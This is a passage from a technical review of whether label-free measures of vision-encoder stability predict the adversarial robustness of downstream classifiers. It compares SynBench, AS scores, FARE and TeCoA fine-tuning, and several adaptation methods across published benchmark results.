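For any one task, the score can rank encoders in the wrong order. Its correlation with clean accuracy is 0.96 for recognising the country where a photograph was taken, but −0.30 for CIFAR-10 and −0.64 for flowers. Ko and colleagues correctly reply that no single score could match every task, because the encoders' order differs between tasks. The score therefore can't replace a measurement on the task's own images.

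### Did SynBench predict resistance to attacks?

The downstream tests in the 2022 version use CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10-C, which adds ordinary damage such as noise and blur to CIFAR-10 images. They include no adversarial attack, although that version describes the score as a good match for adversarial robustness on downstream tasks.

The 2024 version adds a real attack, Carlini–Wagner, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes a prediction. The attack's results on CIFAR-10 have a reported correlation of 0.74 to 0.84 with the score. This is encouraging, but if the test used the same five encoders as the comparison of clean accuracy, the correlation would have to reach about 0.88 to be unlikely by chance.

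A second test uses AutoAttack on linear heads for three encoders of different sizes.

| Encoder | SynBench score | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | SVHN, robust | TinyImageNet, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Ti/16 | 0.01 | 81.9% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 3.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.33 | 95.0% | 32.1% | 5.2% | 33.7% |
| ViT-L/16 | 0.26 | 98.0% | 57.0% | 8.4% | 55.0% |

The score correctly ranks the smallest encoder as the weakest, but it places ViT-B/16 above ViT-L/16, even though ViT-L/16 is much more robust on all three tasks. Clean accuracy puts the encoders in the right order every time.

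Ko and colleagues respond by changing the noise so that neighbouring pixels are correlated, as they are in photographs. The two larger encoders then tie at 0.18 on the standard score. ViT-L/16 scores higher, 0.28 to 0.24, in a variant that uses a linear classifier designed to withstand perturbations of the embedding. The change is reasonable, and by two statistical measures it brings the noise closer to the real datasets. But they made it after seeing the wrong order, so a fair test of the new noise would need other encoders or tasks.

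The same variant can help choose the perturbation budget for adversarially training the head. For three of four encoders, the score was highest when the classifier was designed for a perturbation of 0.2. Training the heads of those three encoders with a budget of 0.2 gave the best or joint best robust accuracy on TinyImageNet, with gains of 2.0 to 6.6 percentage points. However, always using 0.2 would have worked equally well, since all three scores peaked there.

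SynBench's main attraction is speed. Scoring ViT-B/16 at all 50 difficulties takes about half an hour on one consumer graphics card, plus about 50 minutes to generate the noise. Running AutoAttack on 2,048 CIFAR-10 images takes about 20 hours on the same card.

### Lowering the movement on purpose

None of the encoders in these three comparisons is described as adversarially trained, so the studies can't show whether making embeddings more stable makes classifiers more robust. *Robust CLIP* provides more direct evidence because its label-free fine-tuning method, FARE, keeps CLIP's embeddings of attacked images close to the original model's embeddings of the clean images.

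The study compares FARE with TeCoA, an earlier method that adversarially fine-tunes the same encoder to classify labelled ImageNet images. It then tests zero-shot classification on 13 other datasets, without training a new head. The attacks are the first two from AutoAttack, with 100 steps each.

| Encoder and training budget | Clean accuracy, 13 datasets | Robust at 2/255, 13 datasets | Robust at 4/255, 13 datasets | Robust at 2/255, ImageNet |
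|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% | 62.3% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% | 46.1% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% | 60.6% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% | 52.4% |

FARE raises robust accuracy from zero to more than 40% at the smaller perturbation budget without using labels. This is strong evidence that limiting how far embeddings move can make many classifiers more robust at once. FARE's training took only two passes through ImageNet, about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

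The benefit also carries over to larger systems. LLaVA answers questions about images using a frozen CLIP encoder. *Robust CLIP* replaced that encoder with the FARE version trained at 4/255, without retraining the rest of the model. Across four captioning and question-answering datasets, the average score under attack at 2/255 rose from 2.25 to 36.2, while the average clean score fell from 76.2 to 65.0.

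But an encoder can also be robust without keeping embedding movement small. TeCoA reaches similar robust accuracy on the 13 datasets even though its loss depends only on the angles between image and text embeddings. *Robust CLIP* points out that such a loss leaves the length of each embedding free to change. An attack could move an embedding far by lengthening it, without changing the zero-shot prediction, and a raw AS score would count this movement in full.

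The table also shows that a measurement on the original task can mislead. At 2/255, TeCoA trained at 4/255 ranks second of the four fine-tuned encoders on ImageNet but last on the other datasets. FARE trained at 4/255 ranks first on the other datasets but third on ImageNet. The rank correlation between the two columns is zero. TeCoA's advantage on ImageNet is unsurprising, because it was trained on ImageNet's labels.

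The share of accuracy lost under attack carries over better from the original task to the new one here, with a rank correlation of 0.8. Four encoders are weak evidence, but Çağatan and colleagues' results show the same pattern. Attacking an encoder on its original task seems to be a better guide to the share of accuracy a classifier built on it will lose than to that classifier's accuracy under attack.

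### When stability goes too far

*Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* reports an encoder that is stable because it almost ignores its input. The study fine-tunes CLIP with a two-part loss. One part rewards similar embeddings for an image and its JPEG-compressed version, and the other keeps the embeddings of unedited images close to the original encoder's.

| Weight on staying close to the original | DivergenceRadius | Clean accuracy |
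|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.16% |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 66.61% |
| 1 | 0.06 | 67.99% |
| 5 | 0.07 | 68.31% |

Without the second part, the encoder has by far the lowest DivergenceRadius, but its classifier does barely better than guessing among 1,000 classes. A user who chose by DivergenceRadius alone would pick this encoder. Any stability score therefore needs to be read alongside evidence that the embeddings still separate images, such as clean accuracy or the distances between embeddings of different images.

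A milder form of this problem affects the results in *Robust CLIP*. One of the 13 datasets, PCAM, tests whether a model can detect cancer in tissue samples. The FARE encoder trained at 4/255 gets 50.0% right on clean images and 50.2% under attack. Both scores are about what guessing would achieve, so the lack of a drop under attack doesn't show robustness. Without PCAM, the encoder's lead over TeCoA at 4/255 shrinks from 0.5 points to less than 0.1.

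### Later versions of the same idea

Several later papers use FARE's target but change other parts of the setup. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) applies it to models that control robots. The fine-tuned encoder learns to give a picture with an adversarial patch nearly the same embedding as the clean picture, and the rest of the model needs no retraining.

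Other methods add task information back into training. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) credits FARE with reducing TeCoA's overfitting but uses text to guide its own training. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains one copy of the model with FARE's distance and another with a classification loss, lets each learn from the other, and combines their weights. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) adds a loss based on the ranking of matching pictures for models that recognise where a photograph was taken. These choices suggest that researchers see a stable embedding as useful but not sufficient for every task, though the papers don't test whether stability can rank encoders.

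The choice of images can also matter. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) applies FARE to the encoders of world models, which predict how an environment will change. It found that fine-tuning on a general collection such as ImageNet was not enough, and that using images from the task itself was important. This fits Nern and colleagues' finding that one encoder's AS score can differ about fortyfold between datasets. A ranking of encoders by their stability on ImageNet may not hold for images from robot cameras or medical scans.

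### What a proper test would need

A convincing test would need many more encoders. If eight encoders give a correlation of 0.8, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.96. With 40 encoders, the range narrows to about 0.65 to 0.89. Testing 40 is realistic, since Huang and colleagues have already trained linear heads on 42 frozen encoders. But several sizes of one model shouldn't count as fully independent, because they share pretraining data and method.

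The collection should include both ordinary and adversarially trained encoders, and the correlation should be computed separately for each group. Almost any sensible measure can separate ordinary CLIP from a robust version. If the gap between the two groups is large, the overall correlation can be high even when the measure ranks the encoders within each group at random. Choosing among several robust encoders is harder and probably more useful.

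Researchers should use the same perturbation norm, budget and image size for every encoder, both when they measure the embedding and when they attack the classifier. Otherwise an encoder can look more robust only because the attack on it was more restricted. The embedding measure also has to correct for differences in scale between the encoders' embeddings.

Researchers should fix the measure and all its settings before they see results on the test tasks. They could develop it on some datasets and report how it ranks encoders on others, chosen to include images unlike the pretraining data. SynBench's change of noise shows why this matters, because almost any score can be adjusted to put three known encoders in the right order. Researchers should also report results for each task as well as the average, since a user normally has a particular task in mind.

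The attacks must be strong enough that running them longer does not change the ranking of encoders. *Robust CLIP* used 10,000 steps to make LLaVA produce chosen sentences, and found that the same attack was much less successful with 500. Attacks on the embedding also need to be checked by running them for more steps.

The measure should also beat simpler predictors. Clean accuracy on the downstream task correctly ordered the three encoders that SynBench misjudged, and Çağatan and colleagues found that an attack on the original task predicted robustness well under linear probing. A label-free score that does no better than these could still save labels and training, but users should know how much ranking accuracy they lose by relying on it.

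Such a test would take a lot of computation but is feasible. At the speed Ko and colleagues report for ViT-B/16, running AutoAttack on 2,048 images for each of 40 encoders on each of five tasks would take about 4,000 hours on one consumer graphics card, or about a week on 24 of them. Larger encoders would take longer, as ViT-L/16 took more than four times as long as ViT-B/16.

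## What remains of the forecast when the encoder is fine-tuned?

Even if a measure ranked 40 frozen encoders perfectly, that would show only that it works for linear probing. Many users also fine-tune the encoder because this usually raises clean accuracy, so their finished classifier uses a different encoder from the one they measured.

### The theorems need a new score

The two theorems of Nern and colleagues hold for any encoder with a linear head, including a fine-tuned one. But applying them to a fine-tuned encoder requires that encoder's AS score, which nobody can measure before fine-tuning.

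The old score would still be useful if we knew how far fine-tuning shifts the embeddings. If g is the original encoder and g′ the fine-tuned one, the triangle inequality gives

‖g′(x + δ) − g′(x)‖ ≤ ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ + ‖g′(x + δ) − g(x + δ)‖ + ‖g′(x) − g(x)‖

On the right, ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ is the movement that the original AS score measures. The other terms are the distances by which fine-tuning has shifted the embeddings of the attacked and clean images. If neither shift ever exceeds s, the new score is at most the old score plus 2s.

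Users don't know s before fine-tuning, and small shifts on clean images don't guarantee small shifts on attacked ones. Suppose fine-tuning changes the first row of the two-pixel encoder from (2, 1) to (6, 1), and the first pixel is 0 in every clean image. The clean embeddings don't change, but an attacker can raise the first pixel to 0.1, so the AS score rises from 0.316 to 0.707.

### Three ways to adapt the same two encoders

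Nern and colleagues adapted their two adversarially trained encoders to the three downstream tasks by linear probing, full fine-tuning and LP-FT, using only clean images. They then attacked the classifiers with the same budgets as before, 8/255 for the CIFAR-100 encoder and 1/255 for the ImageNet encoder. The table gives robust accuracy, with the AS score after adaptation in brackets.

| Encoder and task | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning | LP-FT |
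|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | 42.2% (0.98) | 3.9% (8.93) | 1.4% (6.44) |
| CIFAR-100 to Fashion-MNIST | 56.2% (2.11) | 40% (6.68) | 36% (4.27) |
| CIFAR-100 to scenes | 56.8% (1.05) | 7.5% (6.86) | 27.1% (3.02) |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-10 | 15.8% (15.7) | 38.4% (12.6) | 44.5% (9.8) |
| ImageNet to Fashion-MNIST | 0% (53.2) | 63.5% (9.0) | 73.9% (5.1) |
| ImageNet to scenes | 85.3% (2.7) | 85.8% (3.8) | 85.9% (3.9) |

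Only the scores under linear probing are available before adaptation, and they are of little use for predicting the other two columns. With the CIFAR-100 encoder, CIFAR-10 has the lowest initial score but also the lowest robust accuracy after full fine-tuning, while Fashion-MNIST has the highest value on both measures. This is why Nern and colleagues' rule applies only to linear probing.

Fine-tuning raised the CIFAR-100 encoder's score on CIFAR-10 from 0.98 to 8.93. If PGD measured both scores accurately, then by the inequality above, the shifts of the clean and attacked embeddings must add up to about 8 on average. Clean accuracy rose from 70.9% to 94.2%, so anyone who checked only that would have thought fine-tuning a clear success.

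A score measured after adaptation is still informative. In ten of the twelve comparisons with linear probing, robust accuracy and the score moved in opposite directions. The two exceptions are the scenes on the ImageNet encoder, where robust accuracy changed by less than a point. The bound on the loss gap is also tighter after fine-tuning. Calculated from the published figures, it is 2.7 to 23 times the measured gap, compared with 12 to 55 times under linear probing. Fine-tuning probably makes the embedding more sensitive in the directions that the head uses, so a larger share of the measured movement affects the predictions.

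### A lower score with a larger loss gap

On CIFAR-10 with the CIFAR-100 encoder, LP-FT gives a lower AS score than full fine-tuning but a much larger loss gap. The lengths of the heads' weights explain this.

| Adaptation | AS score | L(W) | AS score × L(W) | Measured loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 0.98 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 0.73 |
| Full fine-tuning | 8.93 | 1.31 | 11.7 | 8.7 |
| LP-FT | 6.44 | 4.42 | 28.5 | 14.1 |

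LP-FT starts from the head trained by linear probing, whose longest row has a length of 4.4, and fine-tuning barely changes that length. Full fine-tuning starts from a random head and ends with much shorter rows, presumably because most of the adaptation happens in the encoder. The same movement of the embedding can therefore change the class scores up to 3.4 times as much after LP-FT. This difference outweighs LP-FT's lower AS score, and multiplying the AS score by the longest row length puts the three loss gaps in the right order.

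The weights don't explain why LP-FT also has lower robust accuracy (1.4% compared with 3.9%), because rescaling the whole head doesn't change any predictions. Robust accuracy depends on the normalised margins, which Nern and colleagues don't report for the fine-tuned models. In the six rows that compare full fine-tuning with LP-FT, the method with the lower AS score has higher robust accuracy in three, lower in two, and practically the same in one. So the AS score can mislead even when measured on the fine-tuned encoder.

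### Is a high score a reason to fine-tune?

Nern and colleagues suggest another use for the initial score. A high score may show that the encoder needs fine-tuning to transfer any robustness, even though it may not predict how robust the fine-tuned classifier will be.

Their results fit this well. The table above gives a rank correlation of 0.94 between the initial score and the change in robust accuracy from linear probing to full fine-tuning. Fashion-MNIST on the ImageNet encoder has by far the highest score and gains 63.5 points. CIFAR-10 and the scenes on the CIFAR-100 encoder have the lowest scores and lose 38 and 49 points.

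But the encoder or the budget could account for much of this correlation. Every task on the CIFAR-100 encoder lost robustness under attacks of 8/255, and every task on the ImageNet encoder gained robustness or stayed level under attacks of 1/255. None of the CIFAR-100 cases has a high score, so nobody has tested the suggestion at the more usual budget. Also, a classifier with a robust accuracy of 0% can only stay level or improve.

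*ImageNet Pre-training Also Transfers Non-robustness* (Zhang, Sang and colleagues, 2023) compares linear probing with full fine-tuning on clean images for seven more datasets, using encoders with ordinary ImageNet pretraining, which are generally very sensitive to attacks. Full fine-tuning gave higher robust accuracy on all seven. It raised robust accuracy from 3.4% to 15.7% on pictures of pets, but only from 0% to 1.3% on CIFAR-10. The suggestion therefore seems right in a weak form, in that fine-tuning tends to beat linear probing when the frozen encoder is fragile, but the improvement may be too small to matter in practice.

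Using smaller input images is another remedy. With CIFAR-10 images enlarged only to 128 pixels, linear probing on the ImageNet encoder reached a robust accuracy of 57%, compared with 38.4% for full fine-tuning and 44.5% for LP-FT at 256 pixels. However, its clean accuracy was lower and the perturbations were shorter. The initial score was still high at the smaller size, so a user who took it as a sign to fine-tune could have missed an option that needs less computation.

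### The method and the stopping point

All three methods in these experiments ran to the end of training. Li and colleagues attacked their models throughout, at a budget of 1/255 and as often as every 50 steps early on. Their only encoder was a transformer with ordinary pretraining on 14 million ImageNet pictures. The rise and fall in robustness on Caltech-256 was typical of every method, and the peak came in the first three passes through the data. Li and colleagues suggest that the new weights first learn to use the encoder's existing features, and that later training picks up fragile patterns that help on clean images but are easy for an attacker to change.

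Each of the seven methods was scored by recording its clean and robust accuracy at every checkpoint and keeping the checkpoints that no other beat on both. These checkpoints form a curve, and the area under it is larger when the method offers better combinations of clean and robust accuracy.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | Birds | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitFit (bias terms only) | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
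| LoRA | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Adapter (small added layers) | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Compacter (compressed added layers) | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| IA3 (rescaled internal signals) | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Linear probing | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

A measurement of this encoder gives one value per dataset, but the results on CIFAR-10 differ by a factor of 3.5 depending on the adaptation method. BitFit is the best method on the two CIFAR datasets, and Compacter is the best on the other three. Linear probing and full fine-tuning both beat LoRA and Adapter on Caltech-256, so Li and colleagues' conclusion that these two methods do badly everywhere is too strong.

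The stopping point matters more on some tasks than on others. Robustness dropped sharply over the last ten points of improvement in clean accuracy on Caltech-256 and the bird and dog tasks, but stayed fairly stable over the last two points on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues attribute this to task difficulty, since telling 200 species of birds apart requires finer details than telling a ship from a frog.

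They also offer a simple mathematical model in which updating more weights lets a classifier rely on weaker features. The model is mistaken because it counts a feature as two independent features when fine-tuning doubles its weight. Doubling every weight of a linear classifier actually leaves all its predictions unchanged. The experiments don't depend on the model, but they don't show why the methods differ.

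### What fine-tuned models inherit

Fine-tuning keeps part of what an encoder learned in pretraining, so some of the encoder's weaknesses can survive. Zhang and colleagues compared fully fine-tuned models with networks of the same design trained from scratch on the downstream task. The fine-tuned models were less robust to a ten-step PGD attack on all seven datasets. On CIFAR-10, both kinds of model were about 95.5% accurate on clean images, but accuracy under attack was 57.3% for the network trained from scratch and 1.3% for the fine-tuned one.

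Stronger attacks shrink most of these differences. Under AutoAttack with the same budget, the networks trained from scratch fell to between 2% and 19% on six of the datasets, and on flowers the fine-tuned model did better (11.4% compared with 3.5%). The clearest exception is a dataset of noisy letters that Zhang and colleagues made, where the network trained from scratch kept 99.7% of its accuracy and the fine-tuned one dropped to 0%. So pretraining can destroy robustness that a simple task would otherwise allow, but on ordinary photographs even the networks trained from scratch had little robustness.

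The better evidence for inheritance comes from universal perturbations. Zhang and colleagues computed one on the pretrained model and found that it considerably lowered the accuracy of the fine-tuned downstream models but hardly affected those trained from scratch. In a separate test on the letters, a universal perturbation made for the finished fine-tuned model already worked on the model at the start of fine-tuning, which suggests that the weakness came from pretraining.

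*With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of inheritance on a larger scale, using 352 classifiers built from 21 public encoders. Attacks that used only the shared encoder were almost as effective as attacks with full access to the classifier, even after full fine-tuning. Attacks through a substitute classifier built on the same encoder worked well against linearly probed classifiers but were considerably weaker against fully fine-tuned ones.

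This suggests that a fragile encoder remains a warning sign after fine-tuning, since an AS score also measures the effect of an attack on the embedding. But Arakelyan and colleagues describe none of their encoders as adversarially trained, so the study can't show whether a more stable encoder would have given more robust classifiers. They also report that their attack beats a strong black-box attack, but the comparison means little because the black-box attack was limited to ten queries per image, which is very few.

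Zhang and colleagues also found a quantity that seems to predict robustness after full fine-tuning and requires no labels. They used the maximum mean discrepancy to measure how much the original encoder's embeddings of the downstream images differ from its embeddings of ImageNet images. This discrepancy is the largest difference between a function's average values on the two sets, taken over a restricted class of smooth functions. The larger it was, the larger the share of accuracy the fine-tuned model lost under attack, and the model lost almost all its accuracy when the discrepancy exceeded 1.0.

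However, the evidence is thin, covering only seven datasets with no published correlation coefficient. Accuracy fell by 99% on CIFAR-10 and 97% on the letters, but by 70% to 83% on the other five datasets, so CIFAR-10 and the letters may account for most of the trend. The discrepancy also measures how unfamiliar the images are. It could help someone compare tasks for one encoder, but it doesn't directly measure how stable an encoder is.

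Robustness can survive ordinary fine-tuning too. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned an adversarially trained ImageNet encoder on clean images and got robust accuracy of 66.1% on CIFAR-10 and 75.4% on pets, compared with 1.3% and 15.7% from an ordinary encoder. These attacks were mild enough that an ordinary network trained from scratch could withstand many of them. Nern and colleagues' ImageNet encoder still had robust accuracy of 38% to 86% after full fine-tuning, against perturbations of only 1/255.

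Much less robustness remains at 8/255. Nern and colleagues' CIFAR-100 encoder ended at 3.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and Shafahi and colleagues' ended at 0.61% when they let the embeddings move almost freely. The comparison with smaller budgets is rough because the encoders and tasks also differ. But it suggests that a robust encoder helps somewhat after ordinary fine-tuning if the expected attacks are small, and very little if they are as large as those in most benchmarks.

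### Adversarial fine-tuning from a robust encoder

Users who need robustness against larger attacks usually repeat adversarial training while they adapt the encoder. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, Zhao and Bagchi (2025) consider this necessary for high robustness even when the encoder is already robust. A forecast then has to include robustness that the model gains only after the encoder is measured.

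Hua and colleagues adapted the same robust encoder once on clean images and once on attacked ones, and attributed the difference in robustness to adversarial training during adaptation. With a Swin transformer on Caltech-256, this training accounted for 99% of the final robustness under full fine-tuning but only 13% under linear probing. An adversarially trained head thus gets most of its robustness from the encoder, so measuring the encoder should be most useful when only the head is trained.

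The 99% means that ordinary fine-tuning would have destroyed the inherited robustness, not that the starting point is irrelevant to full fine-tuning. Adversarial fine-tuning can preserve that robustness and add to it. In Hua and colleagues' experiments, a robust encoder gave better results than an ordinary one with every method, on both datasets and with both types of transformer. Every method that updates only a small part of the network stayed below 20% robust accuracy on Caltech-256 when it started from an ordinary encoder. Ordinary CLIP, though pretrained on far more data, did no better than an ordinary ImageNet encoder.

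The head's starting weights can also make a large difference. Hua and colleagues first trained a linear head on attacked images, then adversarially fine-tuned the whole model, much like an adversarial version of LP-FT. On dog breeds, this raised robust accuracy at 8/255 from 24.8% with a random head to 45.6%. On CIFAR-10, where the encoder's features suited the task less well, it rose only from 59.1% to 60.9%. The encoder was the same each time, so measuring the encoder alone couldn't have predicted the difference.

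The best method can depend on the perturbation budget. On dog breeds under AutoAttack at 4/255, adversarial linear probing reached 73.5% robust accuracy and adversarial full fine-tuning reached 42.5%, both starting from a random head. At 8/255, linear probing dropped to 30.9%, below every method that updates a small part of the network. Hua and colleagues suspect this is because the encoder was adversarially pretrained at 4/255. Zhao and Bagchi, using PGD on the same dataset, also found that linear probing was best at 4/255 but BitFit was best at 8/255. An encoder's measured robustness at one budget may therefore be a poor guide to another, particularly above the budget used in its adversarial pretraining.

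### Starting from an ordinary encoder

Hua and colleagues conclude that a robust encoder is necessary. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues, 2025) shows that much of the trouble with ordinary encoders comes from how the training begins. With a fixed perturbation budget of 4/255, the model learned almost nothing about the task at first. Clean accuracy started to rise only around epoch 10 on Caltech-256, epoch 25 on pictures of cars, and after epoch 30 on aircraft. Longer delays were associated with lower final clean accuracy, with a correlation above 0.9.

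They propose raising the budget gradually. For a target budget ε_goal and 50 epochs of training, the budget in epoch t is

ε(t) = 0 for t < 12
ε(t) = ε_goal · (t − 12) / 25 for 12 ≤ t < 37
ε(t) = ε_goal for t ≥ 37

The model is trained on clean images first, then on gradually stronger attacks. If the target attack budget is 4/255, for example, the budget in epoch 22 is 1.6/255. When Ngnawé and colleagues instead switched straight from clean images to the full budget, accuracy collapsed and recovered only if the switch came early.

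The table shows results for ConvNeXt encoders, a modern type of convolutional network, at a budget of 4/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

| Encoder and training budget | Aircraft | Caltech-256 | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, fixed | 7.6% / 4.5% | 83.3% / 61.5% | 69.6% / 43.2% |
| Ordinary, gradual | 78.4% / 38.0% | 89.4% / 61.5% | 88.9% / 57.7% |
| Ordinary CLIP, fixed | 3.1% / 2.5% | 61.8% / 42.1% | 2.8% / 1.6% |
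| Ordinary CLIP, gradual | 81.7% / 50.7% | 81.2% / 52.7% | 90.9% / 74.1% |
| Robust, fixed | 78.3% / 62.0% | 85.2% / 67.1% | 86.1% / 68.4% |

On aircraft and Caltech-256, the robust encoder still has the highest robust accuracy. On cars, the CLIP encoder, which had no adversarial pretraining, overtakes it by almost six points. A robust encoder therefore helps with full fine-tuning but is not strictly necessary.

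Ngnawé and colleagues tested the gradual schedule on six ordinary encoders and five datasets, at perturbation budgets of 4/255 and 8/255. It raised clean accuracy in every case, and it raised robust accuracy in about two thirds of the cases at 4/255 and in 28 of 30 at 8/255. They used a ten-step attack for most of the evaluations and AutoAttack only for the Swin encoder, so some of the robust accuracies may be too high.

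These findings are compatible with those of Hua and colleagues, because the gradual schedule was tested only with full fine-tuning. A schedule can't change a frozen encoder, and nobody has shown that it works with LoRA or similar methods. Poor stability is a good reason to look for another encoder if the user plans to freeze it or change little of it, but a much weaker reason if the user plans full adversarial fine-tuning. Rejecting every fragile encoder would have ruled out the best result on cars.

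The results on cars also show a basic limit to forecasting. These are the robust accuracies of all six ordinary encoders at 4/255.

| Encoder | Fixed budget | Gradual budget |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 43.2% | 57.7% |
| Swin | 29.7% | 43.2% |
| ViT | 4.9% | 19.1% |
| CLIP ViT | 3.0% | 58.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 2.9% | 19.3% |
| CLIP ConvNeXt | 1.6% | 74.1% |

CLIP ConvNeXt goes from last place to first, and the rank correlation between the two columns is −0.31. The encoders, images and final budget are the same in both columns, so any measurement of the encoders alone would give the same ranking for each and could match at most one of them well.

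### Trying the adaptation instead

If the training procedure matters this much, a short trial of it may be more informative than a measurement of the encoder. But adversarial training is slow. When Zhao and Bagchi adapted a robust Swin encoder to Caltech-256 on one data-centre graphics card, ordinary full fine-tuning took 2.3 hours and the adversarial version took 13.5. Adversarial linear probing, which trains only the head, still took 12 hours, because most of the time goes into computing the perturbations, and that requires running the whole encoder whether or not its weights change.

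Zhao and Bagchi cut the time to about a quarter by replacing the seven-step attack used in training with a single step. This usually fails when a network is trained from scratch, because the network learns to withstand the single-step attack but not stronger ones. It worked well at the usual budgets when they started from a robust encoder. Robust accuracy under a ten-step attack fell by an average of only 0.4 points at 4/255 and 1.4 points at 8/255. Their experiments don't cover ordinary encoders, where a trial might be less reliable.

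Zhao and Bagchi's results also allow a small test of adversarial linear probing as a proxy for adversarial full fine-tuning, which *A Guide to Robust Generalization* recommends for choosing among encoders. They adapted a robust Swin and a robust ViT to five datasets. At 8/255, with the seven-step attack in training, the same encoder was more robust under both methods on three of the datasets. The methods ranked the encoders differently on CIFAR-10, but the gap was less than a point under both. On flowers, Swin was ahead by 4.6 points with linear probing, but ViT was ahead by 1.4 with full fine-tuning. Choosing by the proxy would therefore have lowered robust accuracy by at most 1.4 points on any dataset, although two encoders are far too few to show that it works in general.
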